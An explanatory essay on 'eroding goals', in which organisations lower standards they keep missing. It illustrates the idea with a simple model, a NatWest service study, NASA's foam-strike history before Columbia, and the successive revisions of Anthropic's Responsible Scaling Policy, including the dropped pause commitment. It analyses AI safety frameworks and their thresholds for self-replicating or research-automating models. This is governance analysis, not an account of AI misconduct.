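# Eroding Goals: How Safety Standards Drift Down to Meet Performance

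## How a goal erodes: the feedback structure and a worked example

Eroding goals, or drifting goals, is a pattern in which an organisation that keeps missing a goal lowers the goal instead of improving its performance. For example, a firm that promises delivery in four weeks but takes eight might start promising eight instead of adding capacity. Peter Senge, a management scholar at MIT, described the pattern in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) as one of several system archetypes, which are feedback structures that recur in many organisations and produce a characteristic behaviour over time.

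The pattern is most worrying when the goal is a safety standard, because lowering one can seem harmless for years. AI companies now set such standards for themselves in published safety frameworks, which state the safeguards they require before training or releasing more capable models. These frameworks typically name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Companies have revised these frameworks, and without a clear definition of erosion, it is hard to tell whether a given revision is erosion or ordinary learning.

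### Where the idea comes from

In isee systems' *Drifting Goals* (2016), the modeller Karim Chichakly traces the formal version to Appendix 2 of Senge's book and treats it as a special case of another archetype, "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix for a symptom draws effort away from the real cure. In Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance*, a summary drawn from Senge's book, an organisation that falls short of a goal can choose either to act to reach it or to lower it.

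Senge was building on Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, the study of organisations through simulated feedback loops. *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, by Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid, redraws Forrester's 1968 model of a growing company as a diagram. The model has both a management goal for how long customers wait and a "traditional" delivery delay. By 1975 Forrester was writing about traditional performance in general. *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, by Barlas and Yasarcan, explains traditional performance as an unconscious habit. People form a picture of how well they usually do, and in time that picture can influence them more than the official target.

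The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called the same pattern "drift to low performance". Meadows (1991) began a newspaper column with the pollution that had led to at least 1,400 closures and warnings at American beaches the previous summer. Someone had suggested national standards for when to close a beach. Meadows objected that this would standardise the definition of pollution and leave the water dirty. She also gave the example of her own jogging, which went from a target of six miles to four, then two, then none.

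Meadows's book *Thinking in Systems* also claims that people tend to dismiss their best results as flukes and remember their worst, so they think they are doing worse than they are. A goal that follows perceived performance then drops further than actual performance warrants.

### Two loops that make a third

A balancing loop is a feedback loop that shrinks the gap between a quantity and its target, as a thermostat does. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes two such loops in the drifting goals pattern. In one, the gap prompts corrective action, which raises performance but usually takes time and resources. In the other, the gap creates pressure that lowers the goal.

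Each loop looks stabilising because it closes the gap, but together they can drive performance and the goal down. Suppose performance slips. The gap widens, pressure to lower the goal builds, and managers lower it. The gap is now smaller, so they put less into corrective action, and performance slips again. This is a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) groups drifting goals with three other archetypes that share this feature. Delays hide the connection from the people making the corrections, and those who do see it may find it politically unwise to stop.

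The most basic reason managers lower a goal is that doing so closes the gap at once, while corrective action may take months or years to show results. Virginia Anderson, in The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, adds that corrective action uses up money and attention and may not work. Unlike lowering the goal, it also requires someone to admit that something is wrong, which in many organisations starts a search for someone to blame.

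Another goal usually competes with the one that erodes. Many of the examples that isee systems lists have this form, such as a company that cuts the quality of its parts to protect profits, or a hospital that accepts a lower standard of care because it is short of staff. In Chichakly's simulated software project, the team ships in month 33, believing it has finished, but only 80% of the work is done and the rest consists of undiscovered errors. Management regards the lapse as a one-off. Chichakly then describes the likely result: customers complain, sales suffer, the pressure to ship the next version quickly grows, and the staff get used to the lower quality without anyone having decided on it.

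Goals also erode more easily when performance declines slowly. *Thinking in Systems* points out that a sudden collapse alarms people and they rush to repair it, whereas during a slow decline they can forget how good things used to be. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a closely related process, in which people come to accept departures from a standard as normal.

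### A worked example

A small model makes the structure easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let S be performance and G the goal, both in points, with time in months:

dS/dt = (G − S)/a − p

dG/dt = (S − G)/b

The first equation is the corrective loop. Performance rises in proportion to the gap, with an adjustment time a of 12 months. The term p is a steady downward pressure, which might represent budget cuts, staff turnover or a competitor's pace. In the second equation, G is a floating goal, which moves towards recent performance. The smaller b is, the faster the goal moves. Here b is 4 months, so the goal adjusts three times as fast as performance does.

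Suppose an organisation starts with a goal of 100, performance of 60 and no outside pressure (p = 0). At first, performance rises by about 3.3 points a month while the goal falls by 10. The goal's fall accounts for three-quarters of the closing of the gap, and the two meet at 70. If the goal adjusts more slowly (b = 36), performance accounts for three-quarters and they meet at 90. (The meeting point is the average of the starting values, with S weighted by a and G by b.) Somebody who tracked only the gap would rank these two organisations the wrong way round, because the one that ends at 70 closes its gap three times as fast.

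With added pressure of p = 2 points a month, performance settles at 76 if the goal stays fixed at 100, because it takes a gap of 24 to generate enough corrective action to offset the pressure. The organisation misses its goal by 24 points indefinitely, and everyone can see it. If the goal floats, the gap settles at 6, which produces only half a point of improvement a month against 2 points of pressure. Performance and the goal therefore both fall by 1.5 points a month without ever stopping, even though the smaller gap looks far healthier. In this model the reinforcing loop is just strong enough to cancel the two balancing loops, so nothing pulls performance and the goal back to 100 or to any other level.

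The damage from a floating goal appears slowly. If goal and performance both start at 100, then after a year under this pressure performance is about 81 with the floating goal and 85 with the fixed one. After two years, performance is about 63 with the floating goal and 79 with the fixed one.

The outcome changes if the goal has an anchor, a reference point that does not depend on the organisation's own recent performance. For example, if the goal moves towards the average of current performance and the original 100, the fall stops with performance at 52 and the goal at 76.

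| How the goal behaves | Performance under pressure | Goal | Visible gap | After the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | settles at 76 | 100 | 24 | performance returns to 100 |
| Half its weight on 100 | settles at 52 | 76 | 24 | both return to 100, slowly |
| Floating freely | falls 1.5 a month | falls 1.5 a month | 6 | both stay near where they had sunk |

A weak anchor is not worth much, though. With only a quarter of the weight on the original standard, performance stops falling at 4.

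The model is crude because it has no floor and revises the goal a little every month, whereas real managers hold a goal for a while and then cut it. Still, it shows that a shrinking gap is poor evidence of health unless one also knows how the goal has changed.

### When lowering a goal helps

Managers may sometimes be right to lower a goal, despite what the example might suggest. Barlas and Yasarcan give a reason to think so. They simulated an improvement programme, such as staff training, in which performance starts at 100, the best possible level is 1,000 and the deadline is 200 days away. Performance decays without effort, and they assume it can rise by at most a net 5 points a day.

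Their main refinement is to separate the stated goal, which management announces, from the implicit goal, which staff work towards. The implicit goal is a weighted average of the stated goal and traditional performance, and the weight depends on morale. While people believe they can close the gap in the time left, they work towards the stated goal. As they lose that belief, they fall back on the performance they are used to, and their capacity to improve shrinks too. Morale also has a short-term part, which depends on how the gap looks over the next 12 days.

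With a stated goal of 400, the implicit goal dips at first, then recovers, and performance reaches 400 in time. With a goal of 450, the implicit goal dips the same way and recovers until about day 175, when morale collapses as the deadline approaches and the simulated staff give up. With a goal of 600, there is no real recovery, and performance stagnates, then declines. Full effort would have reached 600 in about 100 days, half the time allowed, but the staff fell short because the goal looked hopeless given their current performance.

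Barlas and Yasarcan then let managers move the stated goal. The managers can observe performance and its trend, but not morale. They start the goal at 900, lower it steeply, and raise it as performance improves. Within the same 200 days, performance reaches about 500, which is higher than it reached under the fixed goal of 400. Given 350 days it reaches 750, and given 500 days it reaches the full 1,000.

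So a lowered goal can raise performance. But unlike in erosion, the managers never set the goal below current performance plus a minimum gain, and they keep the ideal of 1,000 as the upper limit, so people always have some gap to work on. The two-equation example has no rule that preserves the gap.

Barlas and Yasarcan chose settings for these simulations that seemed reasonable, rather than measuring them in a real organisation. Some experimental evidence is consistent with their results. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues had people run a simulated business with either moderate or very ambitious goals. The ambitious goals improved results for a few participants, but many others replaced them with lower goals of their own, or aimed only to survive once they were at risk of bankruptcy.

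It is less clear how far this carries over to safety. A training programme at 400 out of 1,000 does little harm while it improves. A safety minimum is supposed to mark the level below which an activity is too dangerous, so an organisation that adopts a lower interim target accepts that danger until it reaches the minimum. Unlike the simulated managers, the organisation can also stop the activity until it can meet the standard.

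### Remedies

Meadows advised people to "hold goals absolute" and not set their expectations by recent disappointments, however uncomfortable the gap becomes. In the example, this is the fixed goal, which leaves a permanent 24-point gap. The simulations suggest a limit to this advice, because staff who consider an absolute goal hopeless may quietly work to a lower one while the official goal stays on paper. Keeping the final standard fixed and moving only the interim targets seems consistent with both Meadows's advice and the simulations.

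Another remedy is to tie the goal to something outside the organisation. The Systems Thinker advises asking what drives the goal, since customers' requirements, competitors' quality and internal pressure can pull it in different directions. Its example of an outside constraint is the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, which set targets for the US federal deficit and imposed automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. In 1990 Senator Rudman, one of the law's sponsors, suggested that Congress might change the targets as long as a major deficit reduction came with the change. Changing them would have exposed the targets to the pressures the law was meant to resist.

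Competitors are an awkward anchor for a company's standard. They are outside the organisation, but if they face the same pressure, their standards and the company's can fall together. A unilateral commitment, which a company promises to keep whatever its competitors do, removes that link but leaves the company to bear the burden alone.

Meadows's preferred remedy was to set standards by the best past results instead of the worst, so that the same structure pulls standards upwards. The Systems Thinker calls this version "soaring" goals and finds it in quality-improvement programmes, where each success becomes the next minimum. This approach suits performance that people can keep improving. For drift that nobody notices, The Systems Thinker's *Keeping Performance up to Speed* recommends the more modest step of regularly comparing performance with the original expectation.

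### Telling erosion from revision

One objection is that the template fits too many cases. Almost any standard that is lowered was lowered after a gap appeared and under some pressure, so anyone who dislikes the change can draw the two loops and call it erosion. Kim and Lannon (1995), in *Systems Archetypes as Structural Pattern Templates*, present the archetypes as templates, which have to be filled in for each case. Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, warns that managers who do not know the real variables behind a generic diagram will struggle to find where a change would help. Anderson concedes that some goals deserve lowering because they were misdirected from the start, and calls distinguishing legitimate adjustment from true erosion the key challenge.

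The objection is right about the diagram on its own. But the mechanism makes claims about why a goal moved and what happened afterwards, and a particular case can fail to bear them out. It helps to put three questions to each case:

1. **Was the goal changed because the organisation was missing it, or because of new information about what the goal is for?** A hospital that relaxes a hygiene rule after trials show that the rule prevents no infections has learned something about infections. If it relaxes the rule because the wards keep failing inspections, it has learned only about the wards. Timing is a useful clue, since a revision that arrives just as a deadline or a failed test comes due deserves more suspicion. Both motives can be present at once, and the organisation will naturally emphasise the respectable one.

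2. **Did corrective action slacken?** The reinforcing loop runs through effort. If spending, staffing and attention hold steady or grow after the change, the loop is not operating, whatever the new wording looks like. Barlas and Yasarcan's managers pass this test, because their lower goal brought effort back. The question applies to unchanged goals as well: a stated standard can stay in place while the work behind it dwindles.

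3. **Does the standard return when the pressure eases?** Organisations often promise to restore the old standard once things settle down. In the worked example, two years of pressure followed by complete relief leave a freely floating goal at 64, while even a half-anchored one climbs back to 100. The drawback of this test is that it takes time, and under a pressure that never lifts, such as a long commercial race, it may give no answer at all.

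## Two documented cases: a British bank and the Space Shuttle

### A lending centre at NatWest

Many standards exist only in the heads of the people who work to them, so their decline leaves no written record. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) measured one such standard, the time that employees at a consumer-lending centre of NatWest, a large British bank, thought each customer's order deserved. Oliva and Sterman gathered weekly data from June 1994 to May 1995, interviewed and observed employees, and fitted a simulation model to the results.

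They expected services to be especially prone to erosion. Customers receive a service as employees produce it, so nobody can inspect it first or build up a stock in quiet weeks. Quality is also hard to measure, and producing more takes more people, whom managers need time to hire and train. When there are more orders than the staff can handle, employees can respond quickly in the two ways given in the paper's title, by working longer or by spending less time on each order.

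The central equation describes what happens to the standard when they spend less time:

dD/dt = (T − D)/τ

Here T is the time employees actually spend on an order, D is the time they think it should take, and τ is how long D takes to adjust. This is the floating goal from the worked example, except that τ can be different when T is below D than when T is above it. If the two values were equal, the effects of rushed weeks and slack weeks on D would roughly cancel out.

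When employees were rushing, the standard fell towards the time they actually took, with a time constant of about 19 weeks (95% interval 13 to 29). When the pressure eased, Oliva and Sterman found no upward revision, even though actual time exceeded the standard in more than half of the data.

A ratchet like this can lower the standard even without sustained overload. Suppose employees alternate between rushed weeks, when they fall 10% below the standard, and slack weeks, when they exceed it by 10%, so that on average they meet it exactly. Each rushed week lowers the standard by about half a per cent and the slack weeks don't raise it, so after a year it has dropped by about 13%. (The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 19 weeks.)

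The lower standard then affects staffing. In the model, managers calculate how many people they need from the number of orders and the standard time for each. When the standard falls, they seem to need fewer people, so the original shortage no longer shows up in the calculation, even though no one has fixed it. In this way, a temporary imbalance between demand and capacity permanently lowered the standard and, according to Oliva and Sterman, reduced revenue.

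Nobody noticed, because the centre had no usable measure of customer satisfaction. Managers could easily count orders per employee, which improves when employees spend less time on each order.

Some of the fall in the standard may have been learning. People get faster with practice and rarely lose the skill, so learning would also push the standard down and never up. But practice should help in slack weeks too, whereas this fall followed work pressure. Employees who had learned to do the same job in less time would also have had little reason to keep going over the standard, as they did more than half the time. They seem instead to have been putting back what they had left out. Without a record of what customers received, it is hard to say how much of the fall was learning.

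Oliva and Sterman also used their model to explore policies for improving performance. The equation shows that partly reducing the shortfall would slow the standard's decline but not stop it. In the invented example, enough overtime to halve the shortfall in rushed weeks would halve the annual loss, to about 7%. Stopping the decline requires enough spare staff that employees almost never rush, a standard that isn't based on recent practice, or something that pushes the standard back up, such as regular evidence of how customers are faring.

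The study covered one site for one year, which is less than three times the 19-week time constant, so an upward revision that took several years would not have shown up. The standard also concerned service quality, where a shortfall leaves a customer unhappy. Still, the study provides unusually direct evidence on the last of the three questions for telling erosion from revision, because the pressure eased repeatedly and the standard did not recover.

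### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The impact breached the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. Columbia broke up on re-entry 16 days later, killing the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem to the first shuttle flight, in 1981.

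One of NASA's original requirements for the Space Shuttle was that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", except for material that normal heating wears away. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the orbiter, so they required its heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table.

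Columbia's first flight broke both rules, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had a hard time clearing the launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. But the orbiter returned safely, and NASA continued shuttle flights.

The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam where the orbiter attaches to the tank. NASA initially logged such losses as In-Flight Anomalies. Under its rules, someone then had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board followed what became of that rule:

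| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | First known bipod loss, a piece 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly, without addressing why the foam came off |
| STS-35, December 1990 | Foam missing from about ten areas | Closed the anomaly as "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Two large divots in the tank's foam | Launched the next shuttle with the anomaly still open, for the first time |
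| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece lost; largest area of tile damage in Shuttle history | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another no safety issue at all |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | More foam loss | Called it "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits on the orbiter, 109 of them over an inch | Investigated, and changed the foam over nine missions |
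| STS-112, October 2002 | A bipod piece hit one of the boosters | Logged no anomaly, only an "action" to be completed later |

NASA's response to STS-87 looks the most conscientious, but it is also the clearest case of a floating goal. NASA judged the damage to be outside its experience, thinned the foam and made vent holes in it, then closed the anomaly once shedding had reached an "acceptable level". The board pointed out that this level was the amount the shuttle had been shedding before. The original standard allowed no debris, but by 2000 NASA accepted the usual amount.

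A much sharper warning had come in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis during STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the next day, and after landing, engineers counted 707 dings and one missing tile. The missing tile had covered a thick aluminium plate, which may have been all that prevented a burn-through. In 2003, when another debris strike was discovered on the second day of a flight, managers declined to have the crew inspect the orbiter or to request images of it in orbit.

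The key decision came on 31 October 2002, at the review that cleared the flight after STS-112. The manager of the tank project argued that the tank was safe to fly, partly because foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of them with known bipod losses. The manager also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office calculated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but it left out several known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed any. The board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10%.

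Even if every number had been right, the argument from safe flights would have been weak, because the relevant sample was only the three flights with known bipod losses. If each loss had a 63% chance of destroying the orbiter, three in a row would still be harmless one time in twenty. The true risk was surely far lower, but engineers could not establish that from three flights. They could also learn less from those flights about the leading edge of the wing, where the foam hit Columbia, than about the tiles.

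### A fixed date and a moving standard

NASA was also working to a deadline. Its space station was late and over budget, and its plan to regain the trust of the White House and Congress centred on launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. By late summer 2002, after a series of delays, meeting it required ten flights in less than 16 months. More than half the slides in the administrator's monthly briefings typically covered the days of margin left before Node 2, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

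The deadline affected how managers handled the foam loss. If the flight after STS-112 had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Managers planned to launch that flight on 10 November but gave the tank project until 5 December to explain the foam loss. They then postponed the due date until after Columbia's flight. Senior managers denied there was undue pressure, but employees described a good deal of it. The board found that the evidence supported the employees.

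So NASA did hold one goal absolute, as Meadows advised, but that goal was a launch date. Holding a goal fixed protects only that goal, and whatever competes with it must yield. Here, keeping the date left engineers less time to find out why the foam kept coming off.

The Node 2 deadline cannot explain most of the history, though, because NASA had called foam damage an accepted risk in 1992, nine years before the deadline was set. Budget cuts are a more likely cause of the longer trend, since the Shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade. But by 1990 foam damage was seen as a maintenance problem, and something besides money must have made that view seem reasonable.

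### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan argues that success caused NASA's safety standards to drift. She developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in January 1986 when hot gas escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster joint. In *System Effects*, she compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents and finds the same process in both.

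The problems with the O-rings and the foam were well known at NASA, so the drift did not depend on anyone hiding bad news. The shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies, so one more did not stand out. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When something unusual happened, engineers put it down to circumstances they thought unlikely to recur. After a joint nearly failed in January 1985, they blamed three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, and a year later Challenger launched in the cold. They came to see damage that appeared flight after flight as expected.

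The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger departure from the design. NASA's problem-reporting database included only those foam strikes that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies, so when they gave a strike a milder label, they left evidence out of the database that might have changed their minds.

Vaughan's other main point is that senior officials relied on the project groups for their engineering analysis, so the formal review before each launch mostly passed the groups' conclusions upwards. She calls this "structural secrecy". Adding more reviewers may therefore not help if they all read the same analysis.

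Normalization of deviance overlaps with eroding goals but has a different cause. In eroding goals, people lower the goal because the gap between it and their performance bothers them. NASA kept its debris requirement, which no mission ever met, but engineers and managers stopped seeing the violations as a problem, mainly because the crews kept coming home. Comparing performance with the original standard, a sensible remedy for ordinary drift, might therefore have achieved little. Managers already knew that the tank was violating the specification and believed they had learned that it didn't matter.

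The two processes can easily occur together. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, described both in a passage that the board quotes. He objected to treating safe flights as evidence of safety and warned that under schedule pressure "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

The Shuttle case calls for caution because investigators study the anomalies that killed people. NASA accepted many others, and accepting the harmless ones was ordinary learning. It also stopped flying to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it never did a thorough hazard analysis of the foam, so it had no good basis for concluding that the original requirement was too strict.

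The board's agreement with Vaughan is also weaker support than it seems. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that applies her theory. The sequence of labels in NASA's documents is better evidence, since anyone can follow it without the theory.

NASA reversed its labels for foam loss only after the loss of Columbia. When Discovery flew in July 2005, the first launch after the accident, its tank shed another large piece of foam. This time, BTW Media recounts, NASA paused for a redesign before flying again.

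### System archetypes for accidents

Marais, Saleh and Leveson (2006), in *Archetypes for organizational safety*, adapted the system archetypes to accidents. They proposed an initial set of six for investigating accidents and assessing risks in advance, with examples from NASA's crewed programme and from industry. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, an earlier conference paper by Marais and Leveson, describes the archetype closest to drifting goals, Eroding Safety, which has several versions.

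In one version, managers under pressure lower the goals of a safety programme. Marais and Leveson add a reinforcing loop to the usual diagram. Each time managers lower a goal, they get more used to doing so and resist the next round of pressure less. They also point out that managers can lower a goal more subtly by keeping it and postponing the deadline, as NASA did when it put off the foam investigation past two launches.

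Standards can also erode through complacency, even when no target has been missed. Close oversight lowers the accident rate. Once accidents are rare, oversight starts to look like an unnecessary cost, and managers or regulators cut it. Training and inspection suffer and the risk rises, but the accident rate stays low for a while, so the cut seems justified.

That delay can be very long. If a cut raises the risk of disaster tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 100, a program that flies six times a year, about the Shuttle's pace after Challenger, still has a 74% chance of going five years without a disaster. Marais and Leveson therefore recommend setting the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk. For goals that slip under pressure, they suggest anchoring them to standards that an outside body sets and enforces.

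Some of Marais and Leveson's other structures also fit the Shuttle. After STS-7, NASA repaired the tiles but left the foam alone, fixing the symptom rather than the root cause. They also warn against rewarding the workers who report the fewest incidents, since this teaches people to stop reporting them.

The archetypes are useful for organising what investigators already know, but their value for prediction is less certain. Marais and Leveson call their set preliminary and illustrate it mostly with past accidents, which don't show how often the same loops operate without causing an accident.

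### Missing feedback and misleading feedback

The bank lacked feedback on quality. Managers could have got it fairly cheaply, for instance by surveying customers or checking a sample of finished orders, and would have had useful results within weeks. Each hurried order did a little harm, so even a modest sample should have revealed a decline.

NASA had plenty of feedback about foam strikes, but it was misleading. For 22 years the strikes caused visible but repairable damage, and then one destroyed an orbiter. Until then, more data of the same kind only made managers more confident, and a better record of outcomes would only have shown more safe landings.

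Where disasters are rare, an organisation needs evidence that does not depend on waiting for one, and it matters who has to provide that evidence. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, since operators of a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe. NASA could have tested how well the panels on the wing's leading edge withstood foam strikes, as the board did after the accident.

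## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within a few months. The eroding-goals pattern maps fairly easily onto such a policy. The goal is the safeguards the company promises to have before it builds or releases more capable models, and performance is the safeguards it has ready. The pressure comes from competitors, who may pull ahead while the company waits. Corrective action means building better safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons or security that stops thieves from copying a model.

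An AI company's safety goal rises as its models become more capable, because they need stronger safeguards, whereas NASA's debris standard stayed the same from flight to flight. A gap can therefore open even while the company's safeguards improve. The company can close it by speeding up its safety work, holding back its models, or changing the policy. Some policy changes are easy to overlook, such as loosening the threshold that triggers stronger safeguards or the tests that show whether a model has reached it.

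Critics of AI companies do not seem to use Senge's term, so this mapping is an interpretation, but some of them describe much the same thing. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the pressure to weaken voluntary commitments grows with the commercial stakes, and that the results are predictable when companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, accused Anthropic and three others of "moving the goalposts" on their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

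### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outstrips its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

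This commitment was unilateral but revocable. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had given up the option of changing course.

### Successive versions

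The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the changes below. The last row comes from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Version | Old requirement | New requirement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation | Such abilities, at the level first considered, do not need ASL-3 |
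| 2.0 | Test again after three months of improvements to a trained model | Test again after six months | Frequent rounds crowded out better testing |
| 2.0 | Tests leave a sixfold scaling margin below the threshold | Informal estimates of what further scaling would do | The science cannot support a precise margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards step up | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
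| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, whatever rivals do | Delay only in two situations | One company stopping alone may not make the world safer |
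| 3.4, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it; the rest see a lightly redacted one | Some details are too sensitive to share widely |

The clearest sign of a floating goal comes from 2024. On a page that tracks the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tests that the policy had specified, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic took corrective action on the missing techniques by starting to track the omissions. In the other three cases it changed or clarified the policy. Two of the changes made the rule easier to meet, including one, prompted by the three-day delay, that doubled the interval between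 tests.

The stakes were low, and Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also had a decent argument for extending the deadline, since rushing tests makes them worse. Still, a company that misses a deadline and then extends it has learned about its own capacity as well as about testing, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more in the decision.

The timing of version 2.2 is also somewhat suspicious. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into force. Its reasoning does concern the standard's purpose. At this level, it expected large numbers of people to misuse a model by getting around its filters, and thought misuse through a stolen copy was less likely. That may well be right, but the company reached this conclusion just as it had to meet the standard.

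Some of the changes strengthened the policy, unlike those to the bank's standard. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Throughout, it kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0 and after

Version 3.0 of the policy ended that promise on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

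Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match them. "Highly capable" means AI that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, so neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The promises also don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change.

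Some obligations stayed in place or grew. Anthropic promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever competitors do. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including any gap between its safeguards and the industry recommendations. If a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company grades itself on. Anthropic also promised to try not to weaken those goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is close to a promise not to let goals erode, but it applies only to the Roadmap.

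Four smaller revisions followed by July. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the company writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model must now be able to stand in for a scarce world-class specialist, where significant help to an expert team used to be enough. But the weapon need only threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19, where the earlier text required harm far beyond it.

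Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. Version 3.0 had asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, the pace of progress had to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of automation, and likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explained that if overall progress were steady or slowing, the threshold would not be met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. (A separate route to the threshold is AI that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.)

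Anthropic redefined the threshold twice while approaching it, which looks bad, but it then declared that it had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, without waiting to observe the effect in current models. Four days earlier, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that the company had already crossed the threshold.

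The declaration shows how much the February change matters. The earlier versions would have required Anthropic to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards for AI of this kind. Under the current version, crossing the threshold brings closer outside scrutiny, but Anthropic must delay only if one of the two situations applies.

### The company's case

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls the old policy a partial success. The prospect of meeting ASL-3 pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it implemented the full standard at reasonable cost. It expected the higher levels to be different, for several reasons.

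The policy's thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish. Ambiguous results made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

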